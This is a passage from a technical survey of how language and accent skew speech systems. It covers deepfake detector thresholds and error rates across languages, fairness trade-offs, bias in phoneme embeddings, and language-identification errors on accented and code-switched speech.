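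Outliers are another problem. AST, an encoder for general audio, had a correlation of −0.52, but its rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme points, was only −0.23 and not significant. Rai and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to IEMOCAP, whose recordings the probe identified nearly every time. For wav2vec 2.0, the rank correlation was −0.48 and still significant. Even so, language information may not be the cause, because unusual recording conditions could make a language easy to identify and its recordings hard to classify.

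### Shifted scores

If every score in language B is 0.8 too high, its genuine recordings average 0.8, only 0.7 below the threshold, so the detector flags 24.2% of them. It misses only 1.1% of the fakes, which now average 3.8. A threshold of 2.3 for language B restores both error rates to 6.7%, because the detector still separates genuine from fake recordings as well as before.

This repair requires a separate threshold for each language, so the developer needs a way to identify the language of each recording. If the two languages are equally common, the best single threshold is 1.9. It gives a false positive rate of 2.9% in A and 13.6% in B, and a false negative rate of 13.6% in A and 2.9% in B.

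Xiao and Dang's detector labelled most of the Russian audiobooks as fake, which fits this pattern. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, the Russian scores would have to be at least 3.5 standard deviations too high to produce so many false positives.

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, prove that shifts of this kind never change the equal error rate. After adding a constant to every score, or applying any other function that keeps the scores in the same order, each threshold on the new scores flags the same recordings as some threshold on the old ones. The possible pairs of error rates therefore stay the same, including the point where the two rates are equal.

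A widely used detector built on XLS-R had an equal error rate of 0.21% on the benchmark for which it was trained and 11.2% on In-the-Wild, a separate collection of real and fake recordings. With the threshold from the first benchmark, the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine recordings in In-the-Wild and accepted 0.3% of the fakes, an average error of 39.5%. A better threshold would remove about 28 points of that error. The other 11 points reflect poorer separation between real and fake recordings, which no threshold can fix. This example involves a change of collection rather than language, but the same calculation applies to both.

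The proof also covers an obvious remedy, subtracting the average embedding of the new collection and adding the average of the old one. With a linear head, this adds a constant to every score, so it can change the errors at a fixed threshold but not the equal error rate. When Zhou and Wang tried it, the share of genuine recordings rejected by the detector rose to 93.2%. About 90% of the original test set was fake, compared with 37% of In-the-Wild, so matching the averages moved genuine speech towards the fakes. Centring on the average of genuine speech alone would avoid this, but requires recordings known to be genuine.

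Language also skews speaker verification, where two strangers who speak the same language tend to get a higher similarity score than two who speak different languages.

### Weaker separation

If the scores in a language have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the threshold of 1.5 is only one standard deviation from each mean, and both error rates rise to 15.9%. Raising the threshold to 2.25 would bring false positives back to 6.7%, but the detector would then miss 30.9% of the fakes. The equal error rate depends on the distance between the two means divided by the standard deviation, which has fallen from 3 to 2. It would also be 15.9% if the standard deviation stayed at 1 and synthesis raised scores by only 2 points in that language.

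Borodin and colleagues compared languages while keeping the detector, synthesiser and threshold the same, which isolates the effect of language better than most designs. If the detector catches fewer fakes in one language, all scores in that language may be lower, or the fakes may be harder to separate from genuine speech. A test on fakes alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Tests with both genuine and fake recordings give better evidence of weaker separation. *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* trained linear heads (logistic regression) on frozen embeddings from six encoders, using data in Hindi, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay. The equal error rate on a language absent from training rose with that language's distance from the training language. With XLS-R embeddings and a single training language, it averaged 3.3%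 when both languages came from the same area, such as Indonesian and Malay, and 11.7% when one was South Asian and the other Southeast Asian. With HuBERT, the averages were 7.9% and 20.4%. Since a uniform shift in scores cannot change the equal error rate within a language, the detectors must have been worse at separating genuine from fake speech in the distant languages.

Differences between synthesisers could explain some of the gaps between languages, but probably not all. In *SpeechFake* (2025), detectors trained on English and Chinese did worse on languages they had not seen, especially French and Hindi, even though the training data included every synthesis method in the test. With more training, a detector built on a multilingual encoder did well on most of these languages.

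#### Bias and variance in phoneme embeddings

In *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) compared two possible explanations for why speech recognisers make more errors with some groups. Both concern the embeddings of phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. A group has "embedding bias" if its phonemes cluster around different points from other people's, and higher variance if they cluster around the same points but with more scatter.

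The data were clean recordings of 951 Americans from a corpus designed to test voice assistants for bias. The researchers compared men with women, children with adults, and African American with Caucasian speakers. They also compared Latino and Asian speakers with a group they called "native", which combined several mainland American dialects. To isolate each difference, they left out speakers who differed in other ways, such as children when comparing dialects. They took the 25 most common phonemes, with 30 examples of each per speaker, and computed embeddings with six encoders trained for transcription.

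They tested for bias by training a linear probe to recognise phonemes using speakers from only one group. If Latino speakers' phonemes cluster around different points, a probe trained only on Latino speakers should recognise them better than one trained on a balanced mixture. Both probes were trained on the same number of speakers.

Asian, Latino and native speakers gained a small advantage at many layers, mostly early ones, when the probe was trained only on their own group, though the advantage was not significant for every encoder. This is evidence of some embedding bias, which appeared in some phonemes but not others. Children did not benefit from a probe trained on children. In the later layers, where phoneme recognition was best, the same groups did well or badly regardless of whose speech the probe was trained on. With balanced training, the gap between the best and worst groups at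 the best layer was 4.5% to 7.7% for dialect, 2.7% to 4.2% for age, 1.9% to 3.5% for ethnicity and under 1% for gender, depending on the encoder.

The researchers measured variance as the distance from each embedding to its three nearest neighbours among the same speaker's examples of the same phoneme. They did not use the distance from the average, because the embeddings of some phonemes, such as "r", form two clusters in the later layers, and the average falls between them.

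These distances were larger for children than for adults and larger for African American than for Caucasian speakers. By the final layers, they were also larger for Latino and Asian speakers than for native speakers on most phonemes. Phonemes with larger distances were harder to recognise in every encoder and comparison. Herron and colleagues conclude that bias and variance both contribute to unequal recognition, with variance probably the larger cause.

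They also tested adversarial training, a common fairness remedy that adds a classifier trained to identify the speaker from a late layer and adjusts the encoder so that this classifier fails. Their version added a second classifier that encouraged a middle layer to retain speaker information. Except in the earliest layers, this training did not significantly change the benefit of training a probe on one group. Nearest-neighbour distances hardly changed either, and the small changes tended to favour the groups that already did best. Adversarial training can bring the centres of different groups' embeddings closer together, but the later layers had little bias left to remove.

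The evidence for variance is good but has some gaps. The distances measure scatter within one speaker's recordings, so they miss differences between speakers in the same group. "Asian" covers people with many first languages, whose phonemes may be shifted in different directions. A probe trained on all of them would gain little from these shifts, and the test would understate the bias. Software located the phonemes in the recordings, and if it was less accurate for children or L2 speakers, some of their extra scatter is measurement error.

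A companion study, *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?* (Herron, Hjuler and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that the disadvantage starts early. The researchers trained transcription probes on every layer of eight encoders. The gaps between groups were already present in the first layers and were near their largest in the layers with the lowest overall word error rate. Fine-tuning the encoders for transcription, with or without adversarial training, made them more accurate but barely changed the gaps. An encoder pretrained only on French showed the same disadvantage for non-native English speakers as encoders pretrained on English, so a lack of exposure to accented English during pretraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

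### Unequal classes in the training data

A classifier can also produce unequal errors even when it has learned its training data perfectly. Suppose fakes make up 80% of the training clips in language A and 20% in language B. The optimal classifier combines the evidence in a recording with how common fakes are in that recording's language. For the normal distributions above, a score of s contributes 3s − 4.5 to the log-odds, ln(P(fake)/P(genuine)). The training shares add ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for language A and subtract the same amount for B.

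The classifier flags a recording when the total is above zero, which means a score above 1.04 in A and above 1.96 in B. If half the recordings in each language are fake when the system is in use, it falsely flags 15.0% of genuine speakers of A and 2.5% of genuine speakers of B. The false negative rates are 2.5% for A and 15.0% for B. The score thresholds can differ only because the classifier can tell the languages apart.

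Separate thresholds or equal shares of fakes in training would fix these errors. The effect grows quickly as the shares become more extreme. If 99% of a language's training clips are fake, the optimal classifier will flag about 51% of its genuine recordings in balanced use. If all of them are fake, the language is perfect evidence of synthesis, and the optimal classifier will flag every recording in it.

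The share of fakes varies between languages in real collections. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the evaluation set for a deepfake detection contest. The set is 51% fake overall, but 66% of the Singapore English recordings are fake and only 32% of the Taiwanese Mandarin ones. A classifier with the score distributions above, trained on data with these shares, would have a false positive rate of 10.0% for Singapore English and 4.0% for Taiwanese Mandarin. The contest used this set for testing, so it did not bias any entrant's training. However, Luong and colleagues warn that scores that vary by language may distort an equal error rate computed over all the languages together.

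Classifiers can learn this kind of shortcut from background noise. *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* (2026) trained models on data in which each class of speech had different noise, and found that the models learned the noise instead of the task. The most effective remedy was to add noise from every other class to each training sample, so that the noise no longer indicated the class. The equivalent remedy for language is to collect or synthesise both genuine and fake speech in every language.

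### When it helps to know the language

Language information can also correct a shift. In the two-number example, a head trained only on language A doesn't learn to use the second number, so its scores for B are 0.8 too high. Training it instead with linear discriminant analysis on equal numbers of genuine and fake recordings in both languages gives weights w ∝ C⁻¹t, where C describes how embeddings vary within each class. That variation now includes the difference between the languages, so the head learns to compensate for it.

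The resulting weights are about (0.997, −0.077). The centroid of B has a 10 in the second position, so the head subtracts about 0.77 from every score in B. This reduces the shift from 0.8 to 0.03, while the distance between genuine and fake scores falls only from 3 to 2.99. The wide gap between the centroids lets the head make this correction with a small weight, which adds little noise.

Knowing the language is even more useful if the signs of synthesis differ between languages. For example, long pauses might indicate a fake in one language and a genuine speaker in another. A linear head cannot use pauses in opposite ways, but a head with a hidden layer can if it can tell the languages apart. The signs may well differ, because not every synthesiser supports every language. In the RADAR evaluation set, the fakes in Singapore English come from only four of the ten synthesisers in the collection.

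Both benefits require genuine and fake examples of every language in training. If a language has only genuine or only fake examples, the head cannot distinguish the effect of the language from the effect of synthesis, and will probably treat the language as evidence for that class. A Parkinson's detector has the same problem if its training data include no patients who speak one of the languages.

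Error rates are harder to predict for languages missing from training, because the head applies corrections it learned from other languages. Suppose a third language has its centroid at (0, 10). Its scores need no correction, but the head still subtracts 0.77 from them because the centroid's second coordinate is the same as B's. The detector then misses about 24% of the fakes in that language, compared with about 7% in A and B.

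Training on a wider range of languages should reduce this risk, and some evidence suggests it does. When *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* used two training languages from the same area, such as Thai and Vietnamese, the equal error rate on the other languages averaged 10.8% with XLS-R. It averaged 3.0% when one training language was South Asian and the other Southeast Asian. All six encoders showed the same pattern. This may be because contrasting languages teach the head which differences to ignore, or because a more varied pair makes each test language more likely to resemble a training language.

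Health screening has similar problems with speakers whose language background differs from that of the speakers in the training data. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) studied classifiers that screen people in the UK for cognitive decline. The classifiers were biased against multilingual speakers, and more so when trained on DementiaBank, an existing collection of picture descriptions, than when trained on the study's own UK recordings.

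### Equal error rates and equally reliable verdicts

Even if a developer has corrected every shift and balanced the training data, so that the detector has the same error rates in two languages, its verdicts may not be equally reliable, because fakes may be more common in one language. Researchers worked out the consequences in a debate about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups.

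Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' standards usually conflict, using an equation that holds for any classifier with yes-or-no verdicts:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the prevalence, the true share of positives in the group. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of positive verdicts that are correct. If two groups have the same PPV but a different p, then by the equation they must differ in FPR, FNR or both. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants.

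The same applies to deepfake detection. Suppose a detector misses 6.7% of fake recordings and wrongly flags 6.7% of real ones. In a language where half the recordings are fake, 93% of the recordings it flags are fake. In a second language where only 10% are fake, that share falls to 61%. To make a flag as reliable in the second language as in the first, the developer would have to raise the second language's threshold from 1.5 to about 2.55. The detector would then miss 33% of the fakes in that language.

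Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that represent probabilities. They considered three requirements:

- Calibration within groups: among the recordings in each language that get a 70% probability of being fake, 70% really are.
- Balance for the negative class: genuine recordings have the same average score in every language.
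- Balance for the positive class: fakes have the same average score in every language.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the prevalence is the same in both groups. This holds however the score is computed. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the prevalence is nearly the same in both groups.

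The conflict may be mild in practice. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) point out that most organisations would accept small differences between groups. They found that with that tolerance, many classifiers can have nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values, even when prevalence differs moderately. In the detector example, a prevalence of 50% in one language and 40% in another gives predictive values of 93% and 90%, a difference few users would notice.

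Fakes are usually much rarer than that, and a small absolute difference in prevalence then greatly changes how often a flag is correct. If 1% of recordings are fake in one language and 0.1% in another, the same detector's flags are correct 12% of the time in the first language and 1.4% in the second.

Differences in prevalence between groups also limit how much group information a developer can remove from embeddings while keeping them useful. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) considers features that have the same distribution in two groups, both overall and within each class. Suppose that genuine recordings have the same feature distribution in both languages, and so do fakes, but fakes make up 10% of recordings in one language and 50% in the other. The overall distributions can then match only if fakes have the same distribution as genuine recordings, which makes the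 features useless for detection. Removing only some of the group information can preserve some of the detection signal, but the greater the difference in prevalence, the more of that signal developers lose to reach a given level of equality.

Matsui Smola and Smola also show that if two groups' data differ at all, a classifier can pass any finite list of fairness checks and still fail another one. Many such checks compare the average of one quantity in two groups, so they miss a difference between the groups that is orthogonal to that quantity. A detector can therefore have equal average scores in two languages but very different spreads. Equality between groups also doesn't ensure accuracy. In the cognitive screening study, a classifier that used acoustic measurements treated monolingual and multilingual speakers the most consistently but was the least accurate.

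These theorems do not justify most of the error gaps between languages. They apply when the true prevalence differs between groups in actual use. A lopsided training set is a separate problem, which developers can fix. If fakes are equally common in two languages, it is mathematically possible for a detector to have equal error rates and equal predictive values in both. Even when prevalence differs, the trade-off is between kinds of equality, which does not explain why a detector would make both more false positives and more false negatives in one language. The theorems also do not cover word error rates, because a transcript is not a yes-or-no verdict.

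## Language identification that mistakes an accent for a language

A language identification (LID) system should detect which language is being spoken, but the speaker's accent can confound it. When someone from Warsaw speaks German, the words and grammar are German but some of the sounds are Polish. A system that relies mostly on the sounds may classify the recording as Polish.

Users rarely see the result of language identification, because it is usually the first step in a longer process. Transcription services use it to choose the language of the transcript, call centres to choose an operator, and researchers to sort recordings for training new speech models.

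### Accuracy on native and accented speech

In tests on native speakers, language identification (LID) can be very accurate. The best teams in a 2021 contest with 17 languages had equal error rates below 1%. Accuracy can be much lower for non-native speakers, as Kukk and Alumäe (2022) showed in *Improving Language Identification of Accented Speech*. They built a classifier on XLS-R and trained it on VoxLingua107, a collection of 6,628 hours of YouTube speech in 107 languages. They tested it on studio recordings of 20 native and 185 non-native speakers of Estonian. It identified 99.6% of the native clips as Estonian, but only 51.8% of the non-native ones. Both groups came from the same corpus, so recording conditions are unlikely to explain the gap. Accuracy was lower for speakers who considered themselves less proficient.

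Language identification systems can also misidentify the language of native speakers with a regional accent. In a set of English recordings by 18 native speakers, accuracy ranged from 35% for a speaker with a distinctive Indian accent to 100% for one without any marked features.

Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, extended the comparison to more accents and to German and French. Their main model, trained on VoxLingua107, was ECAPA-TDNN, a 21-million-parameter network originally designed for speaker recognition. The English test speech came from Common Voice and EdAcc, a corpus of conversations between people with many different accents.

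| Language spoken | Accuracy, mainstream accents | Accuracy, L2 accents |
|---|---|---|
| English (two corpora) | 73% and 87.6% | 55.8% and 57.0% |
| German | 93.4% | 61.3% |
| French | 97.5% | 80.1% |

The German and French figures are less certain than the English ones, because there were only 1.3 hours of L2 speech for the two languages together. Bafna and Wiesner also used the Speech Accent Archive, in which everyone reads the same English text, so differences in wording cannot affect the result. ECAPA-TDNN identified 99.0% of the American recordings as English and 72.1% of the others.

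Accuracy also depends heavily on which accents are in the test. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of MMS-LID recognised English in 14%, 57% and 93% of the clips in three collections of non-native English.

### Errors that follow the speaker's first language

When ECAPA-TDNN misidentified accented speech, it often chose the language associated with the accent. Dutch accounted for 82.6% of its errors on Dutch-accented English, Portuguese for half of its errors on Brazilian speakers of English, and Polish for a third of its errors on Polish-accented German. It also labelled some Filipino speakers' English as Tagalog or Cebuano. If the model had picked its wrong answers at random from the other 106 languages, each language would have accounted for less than 1% of the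 errors.

This is expected of a model that identifies languages by their sounds. Many Indian speakers of English replace the "th" in "thin" with a stop consonant made against the teeth, because most Indian languages lack the "th" sound. Among native speakers, such details are excellent evidence of which language is being spoken. VoxLingua107 probably consists mostly of native speech, so training on it would do little to teach a model to rely on anything else.

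### Reversing the order of the audio

Bafna and Wiesner suspected that the models relied on short sound patterns and made little use of words and word order. To test this, they cut recordings of at least ten seconds into equal chunks and reassembled the chunks in reverse order. A ten-second recording cut into half-second chunks, for example, becomes 20 pieces played from last to first. Each piece still plays forwards, so the individual sounds are intact, but the sentence and many of the longer words are broken up.

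ECAPA-TDNN did only slightly worse on the scrambled recording, whereas a model that recognises words in sequence should do much worse. On English with accents other than American, ECAPA-TDNN's accuracy fell by 1.9% when the recording was scrambled in half-second chunks and by 4.4% with quarter-second chunks, which hold about one syllable each. The accuracy of an MMS model with a billion parameters fell by 0.9% and 5.6% respectively.

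This is unsurprising, because these models pool their frame vectors without regard to order. The order of sounds can affect the result only within the stretch of audio that each frame vector is computed from.

A third model, GEO, behaved differently. Its developers first trained an MMS encoder on 3,000 hours of speech to identify where speakers came from, then fine-tuned it for LID. Its accuracy on the same accented recordings fell by 15.8% with half-second chunks and by 37.0% with quarter-second chunks. It was also the most accurate of the three on intact recordings of accented English. Bafna and Wiesner conclude that sensitivity to order makes a model more robust to accents. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on three models, and GEO's geographic training may have helped in other ways.

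The results for American English are less informative because the models identified nearly all of those recordings correctly. A model that has much more evidence than it needs can lose a lot of it and still give the right answer.

### Shorter windows

Bafna and Wiesner also tested how much audio a model needs, which the reversal test does not show. They cut the recordings into windows of between half a second and eight seconds, had the model label each window separately, and gave each recording the label that most of its windows received. The table shows the share of Speech Accent Archive recordings labelled English, for accents other than American.

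| Window length | ECAPA-TDNN | MMS | GEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.1% | 51.4% | 86.6% |
| 1 s | 49.0% | 85.4% | 97.2% |
| 2 s | 62.2% | 91.0% | 96.2% |
| 4 s | 68.3% | 90.4% | 93.4% |
| 8 s | 72.1% | 87.0% | 88.5% |

ECAPA-TDNN did better with every increase in window length. This is consistent with the idea that it uses only short patterns, because a longer window contains more of them and the model can average over them regardless of order. Voting over many short windows does not have the same effect, because if most half-second windows of a Dutch speaker's English sound Dutch, the vote will be for Dutch.

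MMS and GEO were most accurate with windows of one or two seconds. Bafna and Wiesner think GEO had overfitted to long stretches of speech in common native accents. Another possibility is that a few heavily accented seconds can change the prediction for a long window, but affect only one or two votes when short windows vote on the language.

Cutting recordings into short windows can improve some models without retraining. It raised GEO's accuracy on conversational English in EdAcc from 76.0% with eight-second windows to 84.0% with two-second ones. It did not help MMS on the same speech, and it would make ECAPA-TDNN worse.

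### Adding a transcript of the sounds

Kukk and Alumäe had already found a partial remedy. They ran every recording through an English and an Estonian speech recogniser. Neither used a dictionary, so each transcribed sounds as letters even when the letters formed no real word. A simple text classifier then predicted the language from sequences of four letters, and the researchers combined its output with that of the XLS-R classifier. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 69.5% on non-native Estonian and from 74.6% to 90.5% on one set of non-native English. Accuracy on native Estonian stayed almost the same, at 99.5%.

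The method worked best when one of the recognisers was for the language being spoken, which is a drawback for a system that has to cover a hundred languages. Bafna and Wiesner replaced the recognisers with a single program that transcribes speech in any language as a string of phones. A small Transformer with 1.2 million parameters processes the phones in order and produces a vector. The system joins this vector to ECAPA-TDNN's embedding, and a final layer predicts the language. Only the Transformer and the final layer are trained, again on VoxLingua107.

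The phone string still contains the accent, so a speaker who says "dis" for "this" gets a "d" in the transcript. But the Transformer can learn that this "d" occurs within a longer sequence typical of English, a pattern that pooling would obscure.

| Test speech | ECAPA-TDNN alone | Phone string alone | Outputs averaged | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 English, Common Voice | 34.5% | 47.3% | 46.4% | 68.9% |
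| L2 English, EdAcc | 47.9% | 37.3% | 52.2% | 57.4% |
| L2 German and French, Common Voice | 63.8% | 48.4% | 66.8% | 73.0% |
| FLEURS (mainstream accents, 102 languages) | 89.3% | 52.9% | 89.5% | 86.6% |

These figures are averages over speakers, whereas the earlier 57.0% for Common Voice is an average over accents. The combined model raised that accent average to 81.6%. The initial accuracy is much lower when averaged over speakers, so the accents with the most speakers must have been among the hardest.

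The size of the improvement is uncertain. On Common Voice, the two models' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (24% to 48% and 61% to 76%), but on EdAcc they do.

On FLEURS, the combined model's error rate rises from 10.7% to 13.4%, or about a quarter more errors, a loss Bafna and Wiesner describe as minimal. Whether the model makes fewer errors overall depends on how many recordings come from accented speakers. If they gain as much as in Common Voice, the break-even point is about 7% of recordings. With the smaller gain in EdAcc, it is about 22%. Averaging the outputs of the two models avoids the loss but achieves only part of the gain.

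The remedy also did not help on telephone speech in Arabic, Spanish and Chinese. All the models did badly there, apparently because the sound quality differed so much from that of the training data.

### Speech that mixes languages

Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. A Hindi speaker might use an English phrase in an otherwise Hindi sentence and pronounce it with a Hindi accent. An LID system then has to recognise accented English from perhaps a second of speech surrounded by Hindi.

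Patra, Sah and Jyothi (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Speech*, tested a version of MMS-LID on recordings that mix English with one of four other languages. They counted an answer as correct if the model's two highest-scoring languages were the two spoken. They then fine-tuned the model on 80 clips of English spoken with the other language's accent and tested it again.

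| Languages mixed | Recordings | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi and English | 3,136 | 16% | 29% |
| Bengali and English | 4,275 | 1% | 9% |
| Arabic and English | 6,033 | 25% | 27% |
| Mandarin and English | 1,315 | 34% | 41% |

The model usually recognised the main language and missed the English. Patra and colleagues attribute this to the accent. Their best evidence is a control in which they fine-tuned the model on 80 clips of American English instead of Hindi-accented English, and accuracy on the Hindi-English recordings stayed at 16%. Fine-tuning on Bengali-accented English raised it to 28%, almost as much as Hindi-accented English did.

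The American clips are an imperfect control because the model probably labelled them correctly before training, and training changes a model very little when its answers are already right. The accented clips would have made the model answer "English" more often in general, which may explain some of the improvement. Results from stronger fine-tuning support this. One method got 68% of the Hindi-English recordings right, but it also ranked English highly for people speaking only Hindi. Fine-tuning on 80 clips of mixed speech had a similar side effect. The lighter method that Patra and colleagues recommend is a compromise between the two errors, and developers need to know the main language in advance to choose the right accent.

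Another approach is to train systems to name several languages at once. *Code-Switching Spoken Language Identification as Multi-Label Set Prediction* (Mitsumori, Wiesner and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. The best system identified both languages in 96.6% of recordings when its training data included that pair, but in 34.2% when it had been trained on each language and not on the pair. Even this required telling the system that there were two languages, because no single score threshold separated mixed recordings from those in one language. Real training examples are scarce. According to *Code-Switching Detection via Language-Selective Dimensions in Speech Foundation Models* (2026), multilingual corpora contain few mixed utterances, and the larger test sets consist mainly of read or synthetic speech.

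### Transcripts in the wrong language

Whisper first chooses a language label and then writes the transcript in that language. If the label is wrong, the transcript may be useless even if the rest of the system works normally.

Feng, Tan and Pilanci (2026) found in *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* that the small version of Whisper labelled as English all of the American Midwestern English in their data, 91.8% of the English spoken with a Welsh accent and 61.4% of the Malaysian English. They trained a new classifier head on Whisper's embeddings to identify the language, without changing the rest of the model. On accented speech in English, Chinese, Indonesian, Malay and Hindi, the share of correct labels rose from 72% to 97%, and the word error rate fell from 139% to 32%. With the large version of Whisper, the word error rate fell from 40% to 29%.

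Since only the label changed, the labels must have caused much of the original error. However, the new head had an easier task than Whisper's own detector, because it was trained on the accents in the test and chose among five languages, while Whisper covers about a hundred.

In a small trial in the same paper, five people in Singapore and ten in China asked a hotel for an item. One Singaporean's request in English came out as a string of Malay or Indonesian words, nearly half of them "seorang", meaning "a person".

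Such errors also occur in commercial products, though it is harder to say why. In 2024 the Financial Times found that ChatGPT was answering some British users' spoken English questions in Welsh. Business Insider's *ChatGPT appears to be getting confused again* reports that OpenAI blamed Whisper. In *I live in Wales but speak English. ChatGPT is confused*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one affected user had a Welsh accent and had lived in England for 29 years. Another had an English accent and had moved from England to Wales, so accent alone cannot explain the errors.

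*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on Whisper, reports that the model's training data included 9,000 hours of supposedly Welsh speech with English translations. Most of it was actually English speech that a language identification system had labelled as Welsh, and Whisper probably learned to make the same mistake from these examples. This is a clear case of errors spreading from one system to another, but the speakers' accents are unknown, so accent may not have caused the errors.

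Other reports are similarly inconclusive. Sim (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Whisper hallucinates source audio language*, describes English recordings from a medical clinic that Whisper transcribed in Malay. Raphael (2025), in *Issue with gpt-4o-transcribe detecting wrong language (Chinese/Malay/Tamil/English mix-up)*, says that customers' English was being transcribed as Chinese and their Chinese as Malay. The problem had begun within the previous week, which suggests that the software had changed rather than the customers' accents.

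### Misrouted calls and missing captions

Kukk and Alumäe mention call routing as a common use of language identification. Their accuracy figures suggest that such a system would misroute many L2 speakers, but the figures come from corpora, not call centres. A real system may choose among only three or four languages, and callers may be able to correct it by pressing a key. Some errors would do little harm, since a Polish speaker of German might be glad to reach a Polish-speaking operator. But a Singaporean whose first language is English would be stuck if connected to someone speaking Malay. Such errors are more serious when an official relies on the result, as with the dialect software used in German asylum cases.

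In *CAST* (Mishra, Bolla and colleagues, 2026), engineers at Warner Bros. Discovery describe a television captioning system that has been in production since August 2026. It transcribes only English, so it checks the language of each stretch of speech and removes any it classifies as foreign. The engineers knew this could delete the captions of people with accents, so they listed 33 languages that the language classifier MMS-LID often reports for accented English on television. The system sends any stretch with one of those labels, or with a low-confidence label, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a second check.

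In a test on 100 programmes, Whisper alone settled 9,206 of 9,842 decisions, and 530 went to Gemini. Gemini judged 302 of these to be English, and the system removed the other 228. Nobody checked how many of the 228 were English, so the number of accented speakers who lost their captions is unknown. The second check probably preserved captions for some other accented speakers, since the system could have removed them based on MMS-LID's label alone.

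### Speech that never reaches the training data

Developers who collect speech from the internet often use language identification to discard recordings in the wrong language. For example, VoxLingua107's creators took each clip's language from the video's title and description, then used an automatic filter to remove clips that seemed to be in another language. This raised the share of correct labels to 98%. The filter may also have removed second-language speakers, whose clips are the most likely to look mislabelled, but Kukk and Alumäe's account of it gives no figures on accents.

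*MOSEL* (2024), which collects speech in the languages of the European Union, used Whisper to identify the language of about 9,000 hours of supposedly Maltese speech from the European Parliament. Whisper labelled 77.1% of it as Maltese, and experiments with simple filters discarded the rest, roughly 2,000 hours. Most of the other labels appeared to be correct. But Whisper labelled 5.4% of the total as Italian or Arabic, and some of that speech was really Maltese. Maltese is related to Arabic and has borrowed heavily from Italian, so similarities between the languages, rather than speakers' accents, may explain these errors.

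Filters also miss some mislabelled recordings. Mitsumori and colleagues point out that a heavily filtered part of YODAS, a large collection of YouTube speech, still contains code-switched recordings labelled with a single language.

If filters do remove accented speech, the next models will learn from fewer accented speakers and may become worse at recognising them. Filters built on those models would then remove even more accented speech. The Welsh case shows that mislabelled speech can pass from an LID system into a new model. To find out whether the same happens with accents, people would need to listen to a sample of the discarded clips and note the language and accent of each.

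## Deepfake speech detectors across languages and accents

Multilingual tests of deepfake detectors have measured missed fakes more thoroughly than genuine speech wrongly flagged as fake. The largest such test measures only missed fakes. Synthetic speech in 66 languages is fairly easy to produce, but genuine recordings made under matching conditions are hard to obtain.

### Training data and thresholds

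*SpeechFake* lists 18 earlier collections of deepfake speech, 14 of which contain only English, Chinese or both. *FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost all detectors at the time were trained on the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, a series of public contests in spotting fake speech. The 2019 training set has 25,380 English recordings, of which 2,580 are genuine and the rest come from six synthesisers.

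Operators also have to choose a detector's threshold before using it on real recordings, usually from a labeled benchmark. Equal error rates don't measure how well that threshold works on other data. One detector that Yadav and colleagues tested, Wav2Vec2-AASIST, had an equal error rate of 0.23% on the ASVspoof 2019 test set. With the threshold from that test, it flagged 27.1% of genuine Common Voice recordings by American men in their twenties. With a threshold chosen for those recordings, the rate would have been about 3.8%. The men were speaking English, like the speakers in the benchmark, so much of the error came from the change of dataset alone. Comparisons between languages usually involve a change of dataset too.

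### Missed fakes in 66 languages

Borodin and colleagues built LRLspoof, a corpus of 2,732 hours of synthetic speech in 66 languages. The speech comes from 24 open-source synthesisers, ranging from older programs such as eSpeak NG to recent voice-cloning systems. The researchers ran 11 public detectors on the corpus. They set each detector's threshold at the point where its two error rates were equal on six pooled outside benchmarks, five in English and one in Chinese, and used that threshold for every language. They didn't set a separate threshold for each language because that would require labelled genuine and fake speech in the language, which users of detectors often lack.

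The share of fakes that a detector caught could change enormously between languages even when the synthesiser stayed the same.

| Languages | Synthesiser | Detector | Difference in share of fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish and Welsh | Piper | aasist3 | 99.51 points |
| Indonesian and Nepali | Piper | df_arena_500 | 95.27 points |
| English and Polish | Parler-TTS | w2v2_300 | 94.46 points |
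| English and Polish | Parler-TTS | df_arena_500 | 82.06 points |
| Hindi and Odia | Indic-TTS | rescapsguard | 75.38 points |
| Hindi and Odia | Indic-TTS | res2tcn | 59.22 points |

A gap of 94.46 points means the detector caught at least 94% of the fakes in one language and at most 6% in the other. The published contrasts do not show which language had the lower detection rate. They are also the most striking of many comparisons, so a typical gap is smaller.

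The corpus has only one synthesiser each for Danish and Welsh, so the results for each language show clearly which one each detector handles better. The detector aasist3 caught 99.85% of the Danish fakes and 0.24% of the Welsh ones, while ssl_aasist caught 5.41% of the Danish fakes and 91.71% of the Welsh ones. Neither language is therefore harder in itself.

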